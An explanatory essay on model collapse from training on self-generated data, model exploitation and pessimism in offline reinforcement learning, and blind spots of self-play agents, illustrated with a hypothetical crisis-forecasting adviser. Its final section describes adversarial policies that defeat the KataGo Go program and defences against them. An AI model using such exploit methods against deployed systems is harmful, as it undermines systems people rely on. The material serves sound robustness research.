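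Kazdan and colleagues also found that a small amount of synthetic data can reduce the test loss when real data are scarce, while any amount increases it when real data are plentiful. An archive of 200 crises is small, so developers have a reason to use some rollouts. But rollouts can lower the test loss by filling gaps among common cases while making estimates of rare events worse.

Accumulation has not worked everywhere. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, with a different type of model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated, and they do not explain the discrepancy. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation works under standard assumptions, but constructs artificial cases in which collapse is arbitrarily fast when those assumptions do not hold. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Model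 Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regression refitted on data that is replaced each round collapses if "collapse" means that error grows without limit, but not if it means that variance vanishes.

The objection that replacing old data is unrealistic is strongest for models that learn from the web, where old pages stay online. A developer with a private simulator might well discard old rollouts because an outdated model produced them, so the replacement results are still relevant to that kind of training loop.

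### A rare region and its core

Zhang, Du and Luhan tracked one rare kind of example directly in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (November 2026). Each model trained on only 128 examples, which were all real for the first model. Every later model received a fixed number of fresh real examples, and its immediate predecessor generated the rest. After six such rounds, the researchers examined what the last model generated.

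They distinguish a rare region, which contains every example of the rare kind, from its core, which contains the most typical ones. Their image test uses Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common kind and bags as the rare kind, at 20%. A fixed classifier identifies the bags. An image belongs to the core if its bag score is at least the median score of the real bags that the classifier identifies correctly. A run fails if the last model generates core images at less than half their true rate.

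In one setting, 72 of the 128 images were fresh and 56 were synthetic, and the researchers added noise to the codes behind the synthetic images. After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share, compared with 82% without the added noise. In each round, the noise raised the bag region's share of the synthetic images by an average of 2.3 percentage points and lowered the core's share by 3.7, as altered T-shirts took the place of typical bags.

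Analysts who only count the catastrophes in their rollouts could miss the same change. Wars might still occur in 1% of rollouts while typical wars give way to clashes that barely meet the definition of war. The adviser's overall probability of war would look right, but any advice that depended on how wars start or how large they become would be wrong.

The damage depended on more than the amount of noise. In a simpler test with two clusters of points, the researchers displaced either all the synthetic points slightly or a quarter of them twice as far, which gives the same average variance. With 40 fresh points per round and a rare cluster that made up 5% of the real data, 26% of runs failed when all the points were displaced and 52% when a quarter were. When the researchers moved the clusters further apart, displacing all the points became the riskier policy, by about 15 percentage points,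 in two types of model where failure was not already near-certain.

The failure test misses some errors, as the results at very low rates show. When the rare cluster made up 0.6% of the real points, 2.5% of runs failed under the first policy, a tenth of the failure rate when it made up 5%. Noise probably pushed common points into the rare core, and few were needed to reach half of such a small share. A model passes the test if it generates the rare kind ten times too often, or at just over half the true rate. The latter error would bring a 1% catastrophe close to the point where the precaution no longer seems worthwhile. Passing therefore shows that the model has retained the rare kind, but not that it is calibrated.

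### Forecasting collapse from single generations

Running hundreds of six-round chains for every combination of settings takes a lot of compute, so Zhang, Du and Luhan tried to predict the failures from single rounds of training. They first ran a few pilot chains and saved the output. From this output they assembled training sets with chosen numbers of rare examples, trained one new model on each set, and recorded how often it generated examples from the rare region and from the core. These measurements show how a training set affects a model's output, and forecasting from them requires no further training.

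The number of rare examples in the next training set is the sum of three random counts, from the fresh data, the unaltered synthetic data and the noisy synthetic data. Their probabilities follow exactly from the quotas and the parent model's output. Linking six rounds together gives the risk of failure:

*R* = *μ* *P*₀ *P*₁ *P*₂ *P*₃ *P*₄ *P*₅ *h*.

Here *μ* lists the probability of each possible number of rare examples in the first training set. Each *P* is a table of the probabilities of moving from one number to another in the next round, and *h* lists the probability that a model fails when trained on each number of rare examples. The researchers fixed their forecasts before testing them by running the full chains. For the images, the forecasts and results compare as follows.

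| Fresh images out of 128 | Added noise | Runs that failed | Forecast | Forecast by simple copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| 72 | no | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 72 | yes | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| 112 | yes | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

Like the border arithmetic, the last column assumes that each model's clean output repeats the proportions in its training set. Here the actual failure rate was 1.7 to 2.4 times the predicted rate, so a neural network can lose a rare core faster than this calculation predicts. The better forecasts would not necessarily have changed a decision, because both methods put all four settings on the correct side of the 20% that Zhang, Du and Luhan set as the highest acceptable risk.

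The two-cluster test covered ten types of generator. For nine of them, the forecast risk of losing the core was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. The average error was 16.4 points for the standard version of DDIM, which generates samples from a diffusion model without random steps. Outliers accumulated from round to round until they made up 47% of DDIM's samples on the rare side, so the pooled measurements no longer described how later models would respond. Cutting the sampling process short reduced the error to 4.9 points.

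The researchers developed a check for this kind of drift using the first five generators and tested it on the other five. It classified four of these as stable, but only two later met every accuracy criterion, although the average error stayed below 6 points for all five. The check can catch a severe failure like DDIM's but is less reliable for borderline cases.

The forecasts also fail when the source of error changes. Using responses measured without noise, the method predicted an 8.8% risk for the third row of the table, where the actual rate was 35.4%. Analysts who had measured how a border simulator responds to one kind of flaw would have to repeat the measurements if a software update introduced a different kind.

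In this paper, calibration means fitting the forecasting method to measurements. The method predicts fairly well how often chains of models fail, which would help a developer decide how much real data to buy. The paper does not test whether the surviving models give correct probabilities, and most of the "rare" kinds in its tests are much more common than a 1-in-100 catastrophe.

### A loss that ignores confident predictions

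One proposed remedy changes what the model learns from each token. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, start from the observation that a language model gives higher probabilities to text it wrote itself than to unfamiliar text. They therefore skip tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. If *p* is the probability given to the correct token and γ is a threshold, usually 0.9, their truncated cross-entropy is

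ℓ(*p*) = −ln *p* if *p* ≤ γ, and 0 if *p* > γ.

They tested it on two language models with about a billion parameters each, in six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated all the earlier text and the researchers added new real text, so the real share fell from 100% to about a sixth. When the data came from Wikipedia, the Llama model averaged 61.1% on three tests of grammar, common sense and factual recall with the new loss, and 59.4% with the ordinary one. The Gemma model averaged 61.5% and 60.6%. With the new loss, accuracy on questions about the text that the models had regenerated most often took 2.3 or 1.7 times as long to fall below 75% (the paper gives both figures). Overall token frequencies also stayed closer to those in the original text.

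These are modest gains in accuracy and variety, and the loss works against calibration. Suppose the border adviser answers with a single token, "catastrophe" or "peace", and the true probability of catastrophe is 1%. As long as the adviser estimates that probability at below 10%, it assigns peace a probability above 90%, so every crisis that ends peacefully drops out of the loss. Only the catastrophes remain, and training on them pushes the estimate up. The expected loss is 0.046 at the correct estimate of 1% and falls to 0.023 just below 10%. At 10% the peaceful crises count again, and the expected loss jumps to 0.127. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the adviser overstates the probability of catastrophe almost tenfold.

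The same calculation gives a forecast of just under 10% for any outcome with a true probability below 10%, whether it is 5% or 1 in 1,000, so the truncated loss is not a proper scoring rule. In a real language model, a catastrophe would unfold over many tokens, so the distortion could be smaller or take another form. But Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues found a similar risk when they simulated a normal curve whose samples are too narrow. A threshold of 0.85 delayed the collapse, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit. The remedy preserves the right spread only if its bias happens to cancel the sampling bias.

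### Choosing training data for variety

Another approach keeps the same loss but changes which examples the next model trains on. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained diffusion models on their own images and found that later models increasingly copied their training images instead of producing new ones. The images formed tight clusters while their overall range stayed fairly stable, so checking the range alone would have missed the change. The change was clear in the images' entropy, which the researchers estimated from each image's distance to its nearest neighbour.

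Their remedy selects images that are far apart. It starts with a random image, then repeatedly adds the candidate furthest from its nearest selected image until the training set is full. Applying it to an accumulated pool improved image quality considerably. In one comparison at the eighth generation, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images was 44.7 with selection and 75.7 with random sampling (lower is better).

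Much of the benefit may come from selecting real data. In the eighth generation of a test on photographs of faces, 65% of the selected images were real, compared with 12.5% under random sampling. Synthetic images had clustered together, so the real ones were farther from their neighbours. At least for images, this method is a practical answer to the labelling problem that Kanabar and Gastpar analyse. It might work less well for a simulator that makes strange errors, because an absurd rollout is also far from its neighbours and could be selected too.

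Selecting for variety also changes how often each kind of example appears. When Shi and colleagues use no old data, they generate twice as many images as they need with the previous model and keep half. If border analysts did the same with rollouts, and kept every catastrophe because catastrophes are unusual, the share of rollouts containing one would double in each generation, from 1% to 8% after three. The researchers warn that their method can expand the distribution too far, and they offer a gentler version that accepts any image beyond a threshold distance and gradually lowers the threshold. They measure novelty, entropy and image quality, all of which could improve while the estimated probability of a rare event became less accurate.

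### No payoffs, opponents or decisions

In all these experiments, a model influences its successors only through the examples it generates. Nobody acts on its output, and the usual measures of loss and image quality give no extra weight to errors that would have serious consequences in practice. For the border adviser, failing to simulate one route to war could matter more than simulating many minor clashes badly. Images and articles also don't respond to the model, whereas a rival government might change its plans if it learned which attacks the adviser rated as unlikely.

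The border adviser's decisions would also change the training data. A generator that samples at random encounters flaws in its own predictions only by chance, but model exploitation would lead the adviser to the same flaws repeatedly, and they would fill the next generation's rollouts.

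## Experiments that optimise a policy inside a learned simulator

Most of the experimental evidence on model exploitation comes from offline reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by trying actions and collecting rewards. In the offline version, it learns only from a fixed set of records, each giving a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. The border archive could take this form, with a government's moves as actions and damage as negative reward.

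The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of its rewards over time. Researchers usually multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure that most simulator-based methods share. Researchers first fit a simulator to the records, usually an ensemble of neural networks trained separately to predict what follows an action. They then generate rollouts, which are simulated sequences of a few steps that start from recorded situations. The policy chooses the actions and the simulator predicts the results. The researchers train the policy on a mix of rollouts and real records, generate new rollouts with the improved policy, and repeat.

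The simulator in these experiments normally stays fixed while the policy changes, so they show the effects of optimisation separately from those of repeated refitting. In the border loop, one model serves as both simulator and policy, and it changes in every generation.

To compare actions, these methods estimate a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected return from taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the policy afterwards. Each training step moves the estimate towards

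*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, π(*s*′)),

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next situation and π(*s*′) is the action the policy would choose there. Every estimate depends on another estimate, so an error in one place can spread.

### From distribution shift to model exploitation

The problems start with distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those met in use. The records show what past decision-makers did, but a new policy is useful only if it does something different. If no past government crossed the border at night, the simulator must extrapolate from other moves to predict what a night crossing would lead to.

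Compounding error then makes the prediction worse with every step. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in simulators that generate video of a robot arm. Such a simulator learns to predict the next frames from real frames, but in a rollout it has to continue from frames it generated itself. A small flaw in one clip carries into the next, and within seconds a bowl can turn into a blob. Bardhan and colleagues argue that more training of the same kind would not help, because real recordings never contain the simulator's own mistakes.

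*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a limit on how far such errors can mislead a planner. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the simulator's probability for any set of next situations is off by at most δ. The simulator may prefer one policy by some margin when another is really better by some margin. With an effective planning horizon of *H* = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the paper's results imply that the smaller of these two margins cannot exceed

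ε = δ*H*(*H* − 1) / (1 + δ(*H* − 1)).

If δ is 1%, this limit is 0.83 for a horizon of 10 steps, where the highest possible return is 10. For a horizon of 100 steps, it is about 50 out of a possible 100. A simulator can have a 1% error if it leaves out a 1% chance of catastrophe and predicts everything else correctly.

Model exploitation occurs because training searches for the policies that do best in the simulator. The paper defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. When policies can vary continuously, every imperfect simulator is exploitable, even among nearly optimal policies, unless it gives all policies the same value or ranks them all correctly. If some small change to a policy raises its simulated return and lowers its real one, the simulator ranks the old and new versions in the wrong order. If no such change exists anywhere, the simulated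 and real rankings must agree completely. The proof covers worlds with finitely many situations and actions, and it doesn't show that the misranking is large or that training will find it.

### Ten equally dangerous plans

Even a perfect simulator can mislead an optimiser that runs too few rollouts. Suppose the border adviser compares ten plans, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, and simulates each one 50 times. Any given plan shows no catastrophe with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The probability that at least one of the ten shows none is

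1 − (1 − 0.364)¹⁰ ≈ 0.99.

An optimiser that searches for a plan with no simulated catastrophes will almost always find one, and it will report a risk of zero when the true risk is 2%. The bias comes from picking the best of ten results, since the estimate for a single plan chosen in advance would be right on average.

The analysts can easily correct this by simulating the winning plan again. The new estimate averages 2%, because luck in the first runs doesn't affect the new ones.

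If the simulator is wrong, more rollouts make the optimiser more likely to exploit the error. Suppose the simulator underestimates one of the ten plans' chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and gives the others their true 2%. With 50 rollouts per plan, the optimiser picks the misjudged plan only about a quarter of the time, because several others also have no simulated catastrophes. With 5,000 rollouts per plan, it almost always picks the misjudged plan, and simulating that plan again gives the same false estimate. Importance sampling, which produces rare outcomes more efficiently, would have the same limitation if it relied on the same simulator.

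A cautious analyst might report an upper limit instead of the raw estimate. For zero catastrophes in 50 rollouts, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 5.8%. That is safer to report than zero, but it is almost three times the true rate.

### Penalties for uncertainty

The standard remedy for model exploitation is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly. *MOPO* (2020) replaces the simulated reward with

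*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*),

where *u* measures uncertainty about what follows action *a* in situation *s*, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that *u* typically comes from disagreement within the ensemble. The aim is to capture ignorance due to limited data and to leave out randomness in the world itself.

If *u* bounds the simulator's error, a policy's value in the penalised simulator is a lower bound on its real value. MOPO's main theorem then implies, roughly, that the learned policy does about as well as any policy that stays where uncertainty is small. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that in practice the bound relies on rules of thumb about ensembles. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*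 (2026) states that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the records include an expert's decisions.

*MOReL* (2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. As *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it, the method measures how far apart the networks' predictions are for a given action. If the largest gap exceeds a threshold, the method treats the action as unknown. With *U* for the set of unknown situation–action pairs and ⊥ for a state that a rollout can never leave, the pessimistic simulator is

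*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = the learned prediction, if (*s*, *a*) is not in *U*;

*P*(⊥ | *s*, *a*) = 1, if (*s*, *a*) is in *U*.

Entering ⊥ usually brings a large negative reward, so the policy learns to avoid unfamiliar states and actions. However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the code MOReL's developers wrote had no such state and used a different penalty from the published one.

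Conservative Q-learning, from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trains a policy on recorded data without a simulator. It lowers the estimated values of actions outside the records and raises those of recorded actions. Under mild conditions, the policy's estimated value is then no higher than its true value.

How much lower it is depends on the policy's departure from past behaviour. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), with no approximation error the gap is the Pearson χ² divergence between the new policy π and the policy π_β that produced the records:

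Σₐ (π(*a*|*s*) − π_β(*a*|*s*))² / π_β(*a*|*s*).

If the border adviser always recommends a move that past governments chose in a share *b* of similar crises, the sum equals 1/*b* − 1. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the deduction is 1 if governments made the move in half of those crises, 9 if in 10% and 99 if in 1%. The deduction depends on how unusual the move is, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is.

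Researchers usually compare these methods on D4RL, a benchmark in which simulated robots learn to run or hop from recorded attempts. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. In the table, the "medium" records come from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-expert" records add an expert's attempts. The MOReL scores come from *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the other scores come from Sims and colleagues.

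| Robot and records | Imitation of the records | Conservative Q-learning | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.2 | 46.9 | 73.0 | 60.7 |
| Hopper, medium | 54.1 | 61.9 | 62.8 | 84.0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 70.9 | 79.5 | 84.1 | 72.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 44.0 | 95.0 | 90.8 | 80.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.9 | 96.9 | 81.6 | 105.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 90.1 | 109.1 | 112.9 | 107.5 |

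All three pessimistic methods beat plain imitation in every row, so pessimism helps a policy choose better actions. But the results are uneven. When HalfCheetah's records came only from an expert, MOReL scored 8.4 and conservative Q-learning scored 97.3. Expert records may contain too few mistakes for a simulator fitted to them to predict what follows a mistake.

### Overestimation with a perfect simulator

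Sims and colleagues tested whether simulator errors were the problem by replacing the learned simulator with the true rules of each task. The score of the best penalty-based method fell from 115.2 to 7.7 on Walker2d's medium-expert records and from 112.6 to 6.1 on Hopper's, when it should have risen if simulator errors were the problem. On one set of HalfCheetah records, it barely changed. The true rules leave no uncertainty to penalise, so all penalty-based methods become identical in this test and the failure applies to all of them.

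The cause is the practice of stopping rollouts early to limit compounding error. Some situations can occur only at the last step of a rollout. Training uses their estimated values to update the values of earlier situations, but it never corrects those estimates because no rollout continues from them. Training then steers the policy towards whichever of these situations is most overvalued, and the error spreads to the values of earlier situations. Sims and colleagues call this the edge-of-reach problem. In a simple test environment where rollouts covered 10 of 30 steps, supplying the correct values for 0.4% of situations fixed the problem.

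They argue that earlier penalties worked largely by accident, because uncertainty tends to be high in the same distant situations. Their remedy trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate for the next situation. With the true rules, it scored 103.5 on Walker2d's medium-expert records. They add that learned simulators are very accurate on these benchmarks, so simulator errors could matter much more elsewhere.

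The border adviser's estimate of the danger could therefore be wrong even with a perfect simulator. If analysts stop rollouts after ten moves and wars usually start around the fifteenth, the estimate comes entirely from values that were never checked against a rollout.

### Repairing the simulator, or sampling from several

Pessimism keeps a policy away from situations the simulator models poorly, but it doesn't correct the simulator's errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting them with human judgement. A person sees two simulated transitions and picks the more realistic one, and training raises its probability in the simulator relative to the other. People judge realism because, if they judged success, they might prefer a rollout in which an agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall. RENEW asks mostly about situations where the ensemble's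 predictions disagree.

In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number from randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%. Learning a simulator from scratch took about a million comparisons to match 1,000 ordinary records. A program with access to the true rules gave all the answers, so no people took part in these tests.

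In a maze, each move has one correct result. A border crisis can end in several ways, which makes the comparisons harder to use. For two possible outcomes of one move, RENEW models the probability that a person picks the first as

*p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the simulator's probabilities for the two outcomes. If analysts picked peace over catastrophe in 99% of comparisons, the simulator would learn the correct rate of 1%. But if someone asks which ending is more realistic, a sensible analyst might pick peace every time, and training would then push the probability of catastrophe towards zero.

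Lin and colleagues drop the uncertainty penalty altogether. Their method, posterior sampling, keeps ten simulators and draws one of them at random for each simulated step. The probability of drawing simulator *T* is proportional to

exp(−β*F*(*T*)),

where *F*(*T*) is the average squared difference between the current value estimates and those that *T* implies, and β controls how strongly such differences count. A separate term discourages the policy from straying far from past behaviour. Across 18 D4RL datasets the method averaged 91.2, compared with 88.2 for the best competitor, 73.7 for conservative Q-learning and 65.1 for MOReL.

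The simulated returns were consistently higher than the real ones. Lin and colleagues present this as a sign that the method avoids excessive pessimism, and the scores support them for choosing actions. But an adviser that reported such estimates to ministers would be systematically too optimistic. The weights are also a poor guide to which simulator is right, since a simulator gets more weight for agreeing with the current value estimates, not with new observations. On the three HalfCheetah datasets for which the paper reports them, the weights were so uneven that the ten simulators were equivalent to at most two.

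In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained policies offline and then let them continue learning in the task. Pessimistic policies did better when the task stayed the same, and optimistic ones did better when its rules and rewards had changed. A single λ sets the level of caution before anyone knows whether the task will change.

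### Estimating danger over a longer horizon

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, estimate danger separately from reward. They give each recorded situation and action a feasibility score,

*F*(*s*, *a*) = E[max γᵗ*c*ₜ over the next *H* steps],

where *c*ₜ is 1 if the agent breaks a safety rule at step *t* and 0 if it does not. Without discounting, the score is the probability of at least one violation within *H* steps, which is close to what a minister would want to know.

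In the experiments, however, the discount factor is 0.95, so a violation that is certain to happen in 14 steps scores 0.95¹⁴, or 0.49, the same as an immediate violation with a probability of 49%. The score works as a warning, but it is not a probability. The method also deliberately overestimates the score for unsafe and unfamiliar actions.

Looking further ahead made the policies safer. In a task where a simulated car drives in a circle, looking one step ahead led to a cost of 2.40, where anything below 1 counts as safe. Looking 14 steps ahead cut the cost to 0.02, while the reward fell from 1.03 to 0.67. At 32 steps, the cost was zero and the reward was 0.53.

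### Simulators that learn from their own rollouts

Self-generated data can also reduce a simulator's errors. Bardhan and colleagues started with Ctrl-World, which generates video of a robot arm from three camera angles, and trained it further on its own rollouts. In each round, the simulator generates up to nine clips in a row, then 16 alternative continuations that start from the flaws accumulated in those clips. A program compares the continuations with the real recording of the same actions, and training reinforces the closest matches and discourages the worst.

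In 11-second rollouts, the improved simulator scored 14% lower than the original on a standard measure of visual error for the external cameras, and it did better in about 98% of paired comparisons. The researchers also trained a robot's policy on 50 rollouts from each simulator and tested it on a real robot that had to pick up blocks. Average progress was 0.350 without this training, 0.558 with the original simulator and 0.667 with the improved one, although there were only five trials per block. Both simulators still got worse as rollouts grew longer.

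These gains don't contradict the evidence on model collapse, because real recordings determine which rollouts the training reinforces. A simpler variant, in which the simulator starts from its own flawed frames but learns to reproduce the real ones that followed, did almost as well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training the simulator to get from flawed starting points to real targets. This is also a reason to train weather models over several steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines multi-step training with a penalty like MOPO's, for use on real robots.

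Copying this approach for border crises could make rare events disappear. The archive records one ending per crisis, and a reward for matching it is not a proper scoring rule. If catastrophe has a true probability *q* and the simulator generates it with probability *p*, the chance of a match is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

When the probability of a catastrophe, *q*, is 1%, a simulator that generates catastrophes at the correct rate matches the real outcome 98.0% of the time, while one that never generates them matches 99% of the time. Scoring the simulator's stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule would avoid this incentive to leave out catastrophes.

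### Cautious choices and confident mistakes

A pessimistic adviser can make good choices and still give ministers misleading numbers. Suppose it values a plan at −30 units, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as −1,000. That could reflect a 3% chance of catastrophe, or a 1% chance plus a 20-unit penalty for unfamiliarity. If the true chance is 1%, a minister who assumed 3% might accept a precaution that lowers the plan's value by 25 units, even though removing the risk gains only 10. Developers choose λ to make the policy perform well, so the penalty need not reflect how often catastrophes happen.

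The penalty can also be too small where it is most needed. Suppose the archive includes 20 crises in which a government closed a strait, and that closing it carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. There is a 67% chance that none of the 20 ended in catastrophe. If none did, every network in the ensemble learns only from crises that ended without one. Developers sometimes give each network a different random sample of the records, but no sample can contain a catastrophe that the archive lacks. The networks may therefore agree that the move is safe, which makes *u* small and leaves the value of the move almost unchanged. Disagreement within an ensemble is much more likely to reveal an unfamiliar action than an unrecorded consequence of a familiar one.

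Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a real accident in which a robotaxi's software did not represent the possibility that a pedestrian was trapped beneath the car. The car kept driving and dragged the person.

Pessimism could also distort the data used to train the next generation of advisers. A simulator like MOReL's cuts off any rollout that reaches an unfamiliar state. If analysts discarded these rollouts, the next adviser would see few of the sequences of events that might lead to disaster. If they counted all of them as disasters, it would learn to overestimate how often disasters happen.

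### Benchmarks without rare catastrophes

None of these experiments tests whether a method correctly estimates the probability of a rare catastrophe. Simulated robots in D4RL can fall over, but falling is a common result of a bad policy, and the score is an average return. The mazes have fixed rules. Lin and colleagues also used a currency-trading task, but its exchange rates have normally distributed random shocks and drift back towards an average, so the task contains no sudden crashes.

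Tao and colleagues measure safety violations, such as touching a boundary, as a "cost". These violations are frequent, and some of the methods they compare exceed the permitted cost several times over. Their own method had an average cost of 0.00 on four of nine tasks, over 60 episodes per task (20 in each of three training runs). A policy with a 1% chance of catastrophe per episode would get through 60 episodes without one 55% of the time. Ruling out a 1% risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 episodes without a catastrophe, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000.

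The tasks also lack opponents who respond to the policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions the Lucas critique, a related warning from economics that a policy based on an estimated model can fail when people adapt to the policy.

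## What agents trained against copies of themselves fail to learn

Self-play is the usual way to train an agent against an opponent that responds. Because the opponent is a copy of the agent, it always matches the agent's skill level, and developers need no records of how people play. But an adviser trained this way would learn its strategic prior only from playing against itself.

### Why self-play should work

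The case for self-play is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a government can guard only one of two mountain passes, and an attacker picks a pass without knowing which is guarded. If the attacker picks the unguarded pass, the government loses 3 units if it is the northern pass and 1 if it is the southern. If the attacker picks the guarded pass, the government loses nothing.

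The government's safest policy is to guard the north at random three-quarters of the time. It then loses 0.75 units on average whichever pass the attacker chooses, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss. This policy and the attacker's policy of going north a quarter of the time form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that sound self-play methods converge to such an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. If the game favours neither side, a player trained this way will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

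A policy's exploitability is how much more it loses on average to its best possible opponent than an equilibrium policy would, so it is zero at equilibrium. If the government guards each pass half the time, it loses an average of 1.5 units to an attacker who always goes north. An equilibrium policy would lose 0.75, so the government's exploitability is 0.75.

The guarantee depends on which opponents each version trains against. If each new version trains only against the latest one, the government learns to guard the north, the attacker learns to go south, the government learns to guard the south, and the attacker goes back to the north. Every version beats the one before it, but the policies cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A classic remedy, fictitious play, trains each version against the average of all earlier versions. In this game, the average policies approach the equilibrium.

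A second problem in large games is that training visits only a tiny share of the possible positions. Bakhtin and colleagues describe one method whose convergence proof assumes that training visits every situation infinitely often. But Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, and self-play mainly reaches those that the agent's own style of play leads to. Mistakes that both copies share can also persist. If both wrongly judge a position to be safe, neither will attack it, and their results will seem to confirm the judgement.

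### Large encircled groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. Connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Visits measure the amount of search per move.

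KataGo's network learns its win probabilities from positions labelled only "win" or "loss", according to the forum post *Opening study with KataGo*. The labels come from self-play, so a 99% win probability is a forecast of the result against another copy of KataGo. It may not hold against a different opponent.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and it learned only from its own moves. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

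The adversary starts by building a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but does not take them. An amateur would capture the small group inside. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

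The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but only to 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

A forecast of 99% when the true chance of winning is about 3% has an excess of about 6.25 bits, roughly 300 times the excess for the border adviser's tenfold underestimate of catastrophe. But if such a position arose in one self-play game in a million, the error would add only about 0.000006 bits per game to the average, so ordinary self-play would provide almost no training signal to correct it.

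The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. This cycle includes a program far above human level, although some researchers had argued that such cycles fade as players become more skilled. One of the researchers behind the adversary, a Go expert, learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the adversary's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

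KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before them. Years of good results against ordinary opponents had not revealed it. A model that advises on border crises could have a similarly good record and still be badly wrong about one kind of crisis.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developers were already using the first. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions in which an encirclement was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary.

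The second defence was repeated adversarial training. The researchers trained KataGo against the adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

The third was a new network architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might prevent it from evaluating large groups correctly. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program, using 32,768 visits per move, plays at the level of top humans.

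They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table's last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, including the earlier adversaries it was built from, with the computation used to train its target.

| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None (2022) | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
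| Seeded positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

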